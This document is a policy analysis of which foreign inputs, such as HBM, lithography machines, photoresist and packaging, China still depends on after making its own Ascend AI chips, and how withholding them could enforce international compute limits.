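# Foreign dependencies that remain after a rival makes its own AI chips, and whether they can enforce compute limits

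## How AI chips are made and what making them at home leaves out

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and China has built up its own producers in response. The largest is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company whose AI chips are called Ascend.

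A country that makes its own AI chips depends less on foreign chip sellers, but it may still need foreign memory, chip-printing machines, repairs, chemicals, software and engineers. A residual dependency is a foreign input that a state still needs after it can make its own AI chips. These dependencies matter to proposals for international limits on AI computing power because a country that supplies a needed input can threaten to withhold it. China is the main case because no other rival of the United States has a large AI chip industry, and because researchers have documented China's foreign inputs in some detail.

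### From design to data centre

To make a chip, engineers first lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which also checks the layout and prepares the files a factory works from. Chinese engineers did all of this design work for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). But *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) lists EDA software among the technologies for which China has relied on foreign companies.

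A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then builds the transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the film. The foundry repeats this cycle for each layer, then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei's Chinese foundry is SMIC, the country's largest. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for projecting the patterns and is the only seller of those that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It has never sold an EUV machine to China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes machines that deposit, coat and etch, and competes with several American companies.

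SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools, Patel and colleagues report, and they still buy chemicals and materials that only foreign suppliers make. Equipment exporters also typically keep staff on site to help operate what they have sold, according to the chipmaking equipment rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency that runs American export controls. A foundry in China may therefore need foreign machines, spare parts, service engineers, photoresist and blank wafers before it can make any chips.

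The yield is the share of dies that meet specification, and it falls steeply with size because a bigger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of random defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If we assume D is 0.2, the yield is 26 percent for a die of 665 square millimetres and 45 percent for one of 400 square millimetres. The 910C has two processor dies of roughly the larger size, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of roughly the smaller size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei shrank the dies.

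The processor also needs a fast supply of data, or it sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply essentially all of it. The United States has barred the three from selling HBM into China since December 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). CXMT, China's biggest DRAM maker, is trying to supply HBM in their place.

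Packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks by mounting them on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A failure at this stage wastes every good part already mounted. TSMC dominates packaging too. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts a single firm's share of the advanced packaging that accelerators require at close to ninety percent. Huawei depends on packaging more than most firms do. It plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI reasons that most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging needs its own specialised machines and materials, so moving the work to China does not by itself free it from foreign inputs.

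The foreign share is probably smallest in installation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, twelve with 32 chips each and four with the switches. It delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack and draws 4.1 times the electricity. Patel and colleagues count networking equipment among China's domestic strengths and do not think electricity limits the country. Systems like this can make up for weak chips, but they still depend on a supply of those chips.

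### What "domestic" means

The 910C shows that a chip described as domestic can depend on foreign parts. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened several samples and concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was an older generation of HBM. American sanctions barred TSMC from making the processor dies for Huawei, but Huawei got them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The purchase came to about 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two.

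Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Those samples weren't random and may not be typical, and the production figures in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* include dies from both TSMC and SMIC. The safest reading is that most Ascends of that period were designed in China but used dies made in Taiwan, and that Huawei relied on a stockpile of foreign dies while SMIC got its own production going.

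Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC for its dies, but has not based this on a teardown of the chip. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* granted that SMIC's newest process, N+3, had produced a good phone processor, but predicted low yields for the much larger dies of data-centre chips and judged the process not viable for them. Huawei has nevertheless delivered 950s since then. By the autumn, clusters of the 950DT version were running in Shantou and Shanghai, and the AI company DeepSeek reportedly planned to install at least 160,000 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

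TechInsights' objection was largely commercial, so those deliveries do not refute it. A government that wants chips badly enough can pay for a poor yield. But a foundry that gets one good die out of four uses four dies' worth of wafer, photoresist and machine time for it, so a bad domestic process can need more foreign supplies per chip than a good one.

Huawei says it designed the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950 itself, but does not say who makes it. Beijing has told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their tools from domestic manufacturers, but Bresnick notes that China still depends on foreign firms for advanced lithography.

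In September 2026, Huawei claimed that a new phone chip contained nothing made in America (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). That claim does not rule out components from other foreign countries, or foreign machines used to make the components. When the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart an earlier Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, it found Samsung memory, along with CXMT memory in some versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*.

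Whether a chip is "domestic" thus depends on how far back one traces its production, whether to the design, the dies, the memory, the machines, or the parts inside the machines. For enforcing compute limits on a state, the label matters less than which foreign inputs would halt production if they stopped arriving, and how soon.

### How the United States controls supply

The basic tool is the export licence, a government's permission for a particular sale. The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination. Rules issued in October 2022 extended this system to advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, sent to China. In 2023 the bureau added more types of machine and revised its restrictions on "US persons", which limit the help Americans may give to advanced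 chip production in China.

Officials can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review some chip exports. It requires an independent laboratory to check the capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list remote users in China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates, and the Bureau reaffirmed this in May 2026.

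The Entity List names organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, and suppliers need a licence to sell them things that an unlisted company could buy freely. Listed organisations could get around this by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company that listed entities own by 50 percent or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It then issued an order suspending the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even if the extension had been in force, it would not have covered Sophgo's purchase of the TSMC dies, because Sophgo was not a Huawei subsidiary.

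The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American export controls to certain foreign-made goods whose production relies on American technology, software or equipment. Advanced foundries everywhere use American machines, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese company to make chips in Taiwan for a customer in China. A companion rule covers foreign products that contain American content, but normally ignores small amounts. For one class of lithography machine, the 2023 rule lowered the permitted amount to zero. Both methods depend on foreign manufacturers using American inputs, and several companies warned the Bureau that those manufacturers would start designing out the American parts.

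### What a compute limit might cap

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the AI chips a state may hold, make or use, or on the amount of computation it may use for AI. A ceiling on chips needs a common unit because chips differ widely in processing power. One such unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated processing power of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.5 million Ascend chips to 880,000 H100e.

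The United States has already imposed something like a limit on use, though it acted alone. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access, meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence when a data centre would give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at full speed for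 a year, they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Capping capacity therefore also loosely caps total computation, which depends on how long and how efficiently the chips run.

A country's stock of AI chips at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus chips made at home, plus chips imported or smuggled in, minus chips that have failed or gone out of use. Cutting off a factory's inputs affects only the number of chips made at home. It could enforce a ceiling on production and slow the growth of the stock, but it could not remove chips from data centres or control how anyone uses them.

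When a state makes no AI chips, foreign sellers decide how fast its stock grows, apart from smuggling. Each accelerator it makes at home reduces their control. This shift is well under way in China. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* cites figures from the research firm IDC that give Nvidia 34 percent of the Chinese market and Huawei 28 percent. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend already outsells Nvidia there, along with his admission that Huawei cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand. His sales claim is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures, but Huawei is now a major supplier on either account.

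The Chinese government has also limited purchases of foreign chips. Washington has eased its restrictions to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100, but by June 2026, Bresnick writes, Beijing had not approved imports and had told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. A threat to withhold chips has less force against a government that discourages its own companies from buying them, though it still has some. The president of the Chinese internet company Tencent said that the new ban on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term, but he also expected it to speed up domestic alternatives.

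Suppliers are fewer further up the chain. Akimitsu compares markets on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. The leading firms in the last three markets are American, South Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch. But these scores reflect shares of world sales, and a determined state may get by with worse products or with what it has already stockpiled. Once a rival makes its own AI chips, does a supplier lose its leverage, or does that leverage move to the memory, machines, materials, software and people the chips depend on? If it moves, how long does it last?

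## How cutting off a supply can enforce a compute limit

A foreign supplier has leverage only if the buyer would rather accept its demands than do without what it sells. Economists call the buyer's fallback its outside option, and they have developed a theory of economic coercion based on it. The theory helps explain why cutting off some of the inputs China still buys abroad might enforce a limit on its AI computing power, while cutting off others could not.

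### Leverage and the outside option

The modern theory starts with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from trade, but pointed out that one may gain much more than the other. The side with less to lose can then threaten to break off trade unless it gets what it wants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists now apply mostly to firms, began as a measure of this power between nations (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, 2026).

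In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare two options for a government facing a demand from a supplier. It can accept the burden of complying and keep its supplies, which is its inside option, or refuse and lose them, which is its outside option. It gives in only if the inside option is at least as good. A supplier can therefore get its way by threatening to make refusal worse or by offering a reward for agreement. They note that the threat to withhold ASML's lithography machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) compares this to war, which is also a bargaining problem in which the options can be manipulated. A state that expects a cut-off can improve its outside option by stockpiling supplies or funding a domestic supplier.

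Clayton and colleagues also give a formula for the damage. Suppose a supplier cuts off inputs that make up a share Ω of the target's spending on inputs. The logarithm of the target's output then falls by

β/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

where β measures returns to scale and σ measures how easily other inputs can take the place of the lost ones. The damage grows faster than the share. The logarithm on the right is 1.9 if the supplier controls 85 percent of the inputs and 3.0 if it controls 95 percent. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude that even a little diversification can greatly reduce a dominant country's power to coerce. American and allied firms control roughly 90 percent of the world's supply of chipmaking equipment, according to Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*. On this reasoning, Chinese toolmakers may matter more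 than their small share of the market suggests.

The formula applies when σ is greater than 1, so that the target can still produce with other inputs. When σ is 1 or less, losing any one input stops production, however little that input costs. Photoresist is closer to this second case, since a foundry spends little on it but cannot print a pattern without it. The formula also doesn't account for changes over time, and a foundry that loses its photoresist supplier this week may have no substitute now but a passable one in two years.

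A supplier also learns about its customers from what it sells them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two kinds of power a state can gain by controlling a central point in an economic network. Akimitsu summarises them as a chokepoint effect, the ability to deny access, and a panopticon effect, the ability to gather information from whatever passes through. A company that sells blank wafers to a foundry knows roughly how many chips the foundry can make. Under a compute limit, inspectors could check the foundry's declared output against those sales, but they would lose this check if the sales stopped.

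### Four uses of a dependency

Denial means stopping the supply of an input, either as a standing policy or as a penalty for breaking an agreement. The two work differently. A supplier can also ration an input or offer to resume supply.

A standing ban slows the growth of a rival's chip stock whatever the rival does. The American ban on selling HBM to China, for example, came with no compute limit that China could respect to regain access to the memory. For Clayton and colleagues, a threat has to specify what the target can do to avoid the harm, so an unconditional ban isn't a threat. The ban may still be worthwhile if the aim is simply for China to have fewer chips.

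Rationing an imported input can limit how fast a state adds compute. If an agreement let a state make 500,000 H100e of chips a year, suppliers could ship only enough memory for that many. Small monthly deliveries would also make it hard to stockpile memory. But rationing limits only the chips that need the imported input. A state that could make enough memory at home for another 400,000 H100e could exceed the limit without buying anything extra.

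The United States tried something similar with finished chips when it allowed limited H200 sales for a fee. Camba argued in January 2026 that such sales keep China dependent while denying it the best hardware. That was a reasonable expectation at the time, but Beijing later withheld its approval, and rationing sales can't control how much compute a buyer has if the buyer declines the chips.

Suppliers can threaten to cut off a state if it breaches the compute limit. For the threat to work, they have to find out about a breach, and the state has to believe that they would act on it. The state may doubt this because the supplier would lose a customer. Clayton and colleagues observe that a government may back down from such a threat, although one that deals with many countries has a reason to follow through, since the others are watching.

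The fourth and last use is to restore a supply as a reward when the rival accepts a limit or resumes complying with one. Only this use can turn an existing ban into a bargaining tool.

A supplier can threaten to cut off only what it still supplies. Once an input is banned, the target goes without it whether or not it complies with the limit, so the ban doesn't affect its choice. For instance, the Dutch and American governments can offer China EUV machines but cannot threaten to cut them off. The same is true of HBM, except for whatever still leaks through the ban. Chinese factories still buy chemicals and materials abroad, so suppliers could threaten to cut those off. A government that bans an input therefore slows its rival's growth now but gives up a penalty it could have used later.

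A government that has already cut off a supply can lift the ban so that it can threaten another cut-off later. But the rival can stockpile while sales are allowed. A year of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sales might leave China with several months of memory in storage, which would delay the effect of the next cut-off by that long.

Rewards also differ in how easily a supplier can take them back. A supplier that rewards compliance with photoresist can stop the next shipment. If it sends a lithography machine, it has given most of the reward at once and can later withhold only parts and service. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts tighter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips for a related reason. An AI chip typically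 lasts only a few years, while a factory can go on making chips for many years after its owner has left the agreement.

### How much compute a cut-off withholds

Cutting off a supply reduces output only during the enforcement window, which is the replacement time minus the buffer. The buffer is the time after the cut-off during which stockpiles and workarounds keep output unchanged. The replacement time runs from the cut-off until domestic or smuggled supply has restored the lost output.

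Other industries give a rough idea of how long stockpiles last and how quickly buyers can replace a lost supply. Camba reports that the American defence stockpile of rare earths could keep selected production going for several months, and that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets. European countries replaced most of their Russian energy imports in less than two years. These examples don't show how long a chip factory could keep running, but stockpiles that last for months and replacement times of a few years are not unusual.

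Let Y be a state's yearly output of AI chips, f the share of that output that needs the foreign input, b the buffer and s the replacement time, with b and s both counted from the cut-off. The compute withheld by time T is then

f × Y × max(0, min(T, s) − b)

The total loss is zero while the buffer lasts, then grows steadily until the replacement arrives at time s.

In a hypothetical example, a state has 3 million H100e and makes another 1 million a year. Sixty percent of its output needs the foreign input, its buffer lasts half a year, and replacing the input takes at least two years. After two years, the state would have 5.0 million H100e without a cut-off and 4.1 million with one. The difference of 0.9 million comes from losing 0.6 million a year of production for the year and a half after the buffer runs out.

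The table shows the stock after two years, in millions of H100e, for different buffers and replacement times, with everything else held the same. A figure of 5.0 means that the cut-off had no effect.

| Buffer | Replaced after 1 year | Replaced after 1.5 years | Replaced after 2 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.55 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| 6 months | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
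| 18 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

An extra six months of stockpile helps the state as much as finding a replacement six months sooner. Stockpiling is probably easier, at least for an input that keeps well and takes up little space.

Even in the worst case in the table, the state ends up with more chips than it started with, because its existing chips keep running. In the main example, if replacement arrives after exactly two years, the state reaches 5.0 million H100e about eleven months late. The delay in years is f × (s − b), so it does not depend on how many chips the state makes.

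*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) explains that the political scientist David Baldwin argued for judging economic pressure against what would have happened without it, because full compliance almost never occurs. By his standard, the relevant comparison is between 4.1 and 5.0 million. Whether that 18 percent reduction is worth the trouble depends on what the limit is for.

The formula leaves out gradual replacement and growth in output. Replacement rarely arrives all at once. If domestic supply grew steadily from nothing at the end of the buffer to full replacement at two years, the loss would be half as large, 0.45 million H100e. Growth in output makes the loss larger. A state that started at 1 million H100e a year and doubled its output annually would lose about 2.2 million over the two years. But it would still finish with 5.1 million, more than the state with flat output would have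 had without a cut-off.

The state can also choose which industries get the remaining supply. If AI chips used a tenth of a country's supply of some chemical, a six-month stock for the whole industry would last the AI chips five years, provided the government was willing to cut off other users, such as makers of chips for phones and cars. An estimate of how long a stock would last the entire industry may therefore greatly understate how long a country could keep making AI chips.

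Suppliers also benefit, though slowly, as the state's existing chips wear out. If chips lasted five years, a stock of 3 million H100e would lose 600,000 a year. The state in the example could make only 400,000 a year during the window, so its stock would begin to shrink. The decline could be slower than this, because a government short of new chips would presumably run its old ones longer than a commercial operator would.

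Cutting off two inputs together may reduce output no more than cutting off one, so adding up the windows for different inputs can overstate the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that every chip needs imported memory, with a buffer of one year and a replacement time of three years, and imported photoresist, with a buffer of three months and a replacement time of eighteen months. The factory would lose two years of output if only memory were cut off, and fifteen months if only photoresist were. If both supplies stop on the same day, the factory runs out of photoresist after three months and stands idle until month 18, with nine months' worth of memory still in stock. It then runs until that memory is used up in month 27, and stands idle again until the end of the third year. The total loss is two years of output, the same as for memory alone.

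*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across different relationships, but the paper is about harm to a whole economy. Cutting off more inputs can hurt more industries even when it does not reduce the number of AI chips any further. Suppliers will never know exactly how much of each input the state has stored, so cutting off several also protects them against a wrong estimate.

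### Relative and absolute limits

A relative limit compares one state's compute with another's. The United States and China might agree, for instance, that China's stock should not exceed a fifth of America's. If the American stock were 20 million H100e after two years, the cut-off in the main example would reduce China's stock from 25 percent of America's to 20.5 percent. This would remove most of the excess but leave China slightly over the limit.

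An absolute limit is a fixed number of chips or operations, regardless of how much computing power anyone else has. A chip shortage is much less useful for enforcing this kind of limit, because a country with a shortage can still have enough chips to train a large model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, so chips equivalent to a million H100s would perform that many operations in about two weeks. The Ascend chips that Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026 would take about sixteen days.

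In practice it would take longer, because linking a million chips for a single training run is difficult and a developer also needs compute for experiments and for serving users. But a state far behind the United States in chips could still train a model of that size within months.

A chip shortage helps less when the limit is stricter. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100e could complete in about three days. The state in the example still has 4.1 million H100e after the cut-off. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100e, to make such a run impractical on hidden chips. Even under favourable assumptions, 16 H100e would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. No cut-off of factory inputs could bring a country down to that level. Scher and colleagues also argue that the risk comes from the absolute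 number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the world's total.

Better algorithms further weaken the effect of a cut-off. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over the eighteen months that the cut-off reduces output in the example, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about five, which would far more than offset an 18 percent smaller stock. Partly for this reason, their draft also restricts AI research.

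Under an absolute limit, denial has to work as a deterrent. A forbidden training run might take weeks and the buffer might last for months, so denial could not stop the run in time and could only penalize the state afterwards. The expected loss is the probability that the suppliers detect the breach and act on it, multiplied by the compute they would withhold. If that probability were one half, the state in the example would expect to lose 450,000 H100e, or a little over five months of output. A government might well accept that loss if it thought the forbidden model would bring it a decisive advantage, but probably not if it was only tempted to cheat a little.

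### What agreement proposals say about chipmaking inputs

Most proposals for limiting AI by treaty focus more on monitoring chips than on the inputs for making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include tracking chip production, three include inspecting chip factories, and only two include export controls on factory equipment. Those two are also the only ones that include caps on production. The comparison has no category for withholding materials, spare parts or servicing.

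One of those two, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would have a technical body monitor chip production from the making of HBM and processor dies through final assembly, along with key inputs. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment by consensus. The Council would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. It could also cap yearly chip production, but since it decides by consensus, a cap on Chinese output would need China's consent.

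They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own but still think monitoring production is quite feasible. That is plausible while China cooperates, because inspectors could visit SMIC's factories much as they would visit TSMC's. Enforcement would be harder if China left the agreement, sent the inspectors home and kept its factories running. The draft's export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would then apply, since they are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. But controls on new machines would do little about the tens of billions of dollars' worth that China already has.

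*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is the other proposal that includes equipment controls. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines export controls on chips and tools, production quotas and monitoring of key materials with limits built into the chips. But Chinese companies design the Ascend and other domestic chips, so Beijing would have to agree to include such limits in them. Other governments could use foreign materials to press for that agreement, but only if they were prepared to withhold the materials as well as monitor them.

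*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closer to denial. It lists restricting access to equipment such as EUV machines and to materials such as silicon wafers, and rates the technological readiness of this measure as medium, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. It gives a high rating to verifying that a factory has shut down, which other states could do with satellite images and electricity monitoring. The ratings do not measure how long a state with large stockpiles and its own toolmakers could hold out.

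Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could, in the worst case, halt chip production altogether, because so few companies make the memory, the EUV machines and the most advanced processors. That is right for the world's leading chips, but it leaves out the Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT, which would matter most if China broke the agreement. They also argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. This is probably true, but a state that had openly left an agreement would not need to hide one. Their assessment is purely technical and sets aside questions of sovereignty. Without China's consent, other governments could halt production at SMIC only by using force or by cutting off something it could not replace.

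Concentration also helps an agreement by reducing the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls do this by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, though they discuss detecting violations rather than enforcement. China's cooperation is already essential because it has its own chip industry.

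Denial might still allow time to develop a better means of enforcement. Future chips could measure their own use and report it to inspectors, so an agreement would depend less on who supplies the factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites estimates of eighteen months to four years to develop such features and another four years to deploy them widely enough. He warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect development to take two to five years and think that engineers could then modify existing chips in one or two more, if governments were already tracking those chips. Even the fastest of these schedules would require an enforcement window of about three years, twice the eighteen months in the main example.

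## High-bandwidth memory

Two years after the United States banned HBM sales to China, enough evidence exists to estimate how long China's stockpile lasted, how soon Chinese memory makers can replace the banned supply, and how much computing power the ban keeps from China until then.

### How manufacturers make HBM

To make HBM, a memory maker starts with DRAM dies, which it builds on wafers much like memory for phones and computers. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones, so fewer fit on a wafer. They do not need the newest lithography, which helps CXMT because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The leading firms often used established processes for HBM2E and HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. From slowest to fastest, the generations are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

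Stacking the dies is harder. The maker etches deep, narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which carry signals and power through the stack. It then glues the wafer to a carrier to keep it from breaking, grinds it down to a few tens of microns, and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor, and joins each die to the one below with tiny solder bumps. It tests the dies along the way and the whole stack at the end. A stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data connections and can move up to 1.2 terabytes a second. Eight dies of the usual size hold 24 gigabytes and twelve hold 36.

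Epoch AI finds that American export controls on chip-stacking equipment cover the machines that fill the vias with copper and some that etch them, but few that thin, align and bond the wafers. China can therefore still import much of this equipment.

A stack works only if every layer works. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers succeeds with probability pⁿ, so small losses per layer compound quickly.

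| Success rate per layer | Good stacks, 8 layers | Good stacks, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 84% | 25% | 12% |

In October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT's yield on HBM3E was only 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix (via The Standard). If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, CXMT would succeed on each layer about 84 percent of the time and SK Hynix about 96 percent. Some losses probably occur earlier, in the dies themselves, so these per-layer figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that CXMT could be fairly close to SK Hynix at each step and still throw away most of its stacks.

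A failed stack wastes all the dies in it. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT uses 32 dies for every good eight-layer stack, while SK Hynix uses about eleven. One remedy is to build shorter stacks. Huawei lists two versions of the Ascend 950DT, the HBM model in its 950 series, with 96 and 144 gigabytes of memory but the same bandwidth. Epoch AI expects this year's chips to be the 96-gigabyte version, because CXMT is more likely to manage eight layers than twelve.

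### The ban and the stockpile

The December 2024 rule covers HBM whose bandwidth per unit area exceeds a set limit, but exempts memory that a packaging firm has already attached to a processor, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Officials classify such a package by its processor's performance, and smugglers later exploited this.

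Chinese firms stocked up before the rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they bought more than 10 million stacks, and it uses 13 million in its calculations, each holding 16 gigabytes. It assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight. If one package in five fails during assembly, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks that smuggled memory also went into the 2025 chips, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. It assumes that Huawei uses up the rest in 2026.

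By this estimate, the buffer lasted up to two years. Huawei's production grew during that time, from about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. The estimate of how much stock was left at the start of 2026 depends on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 70 percent, there was enough left for 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90 percent, enough for 410,000.

The stockpile also became outdated. Most of it was HBM2E, which is too slow for the 950DT and comes in stacks that are too small, so Huawei could use it only by continuing to make the older 910C. A state that stockpiles memory therefore commits part of its future production to an old design.

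Signs of a shortage had appeared by the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised prices for their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs held back production. In early December, 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reported that some companies that had switched to Ascend in the previous two months would not receive their 950DTs until the second half of 2027. These reports don't prove that the stockpile has run out, because the Taiwanese news site attributes the wait to demand after the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, and memory is scarce everywhere. SK Hynix said in its third-quarter earnings call that demand was overwhelming supply.

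### Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's production more than processor dies do, so it estimates output by adding up the chips each source of memory can support. The table shows its median estimates for 2026. The last column converts them to H100e, counting a 950 as about 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
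| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Only about 14 percent of Huawei's computing power for the year comes from chips with Chinese HBM, and 43 percent from chips with foreign HBM.

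The figure for Chinese HBM starts from SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to it each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each level only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 because other Chinese chip designers will want more of it, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

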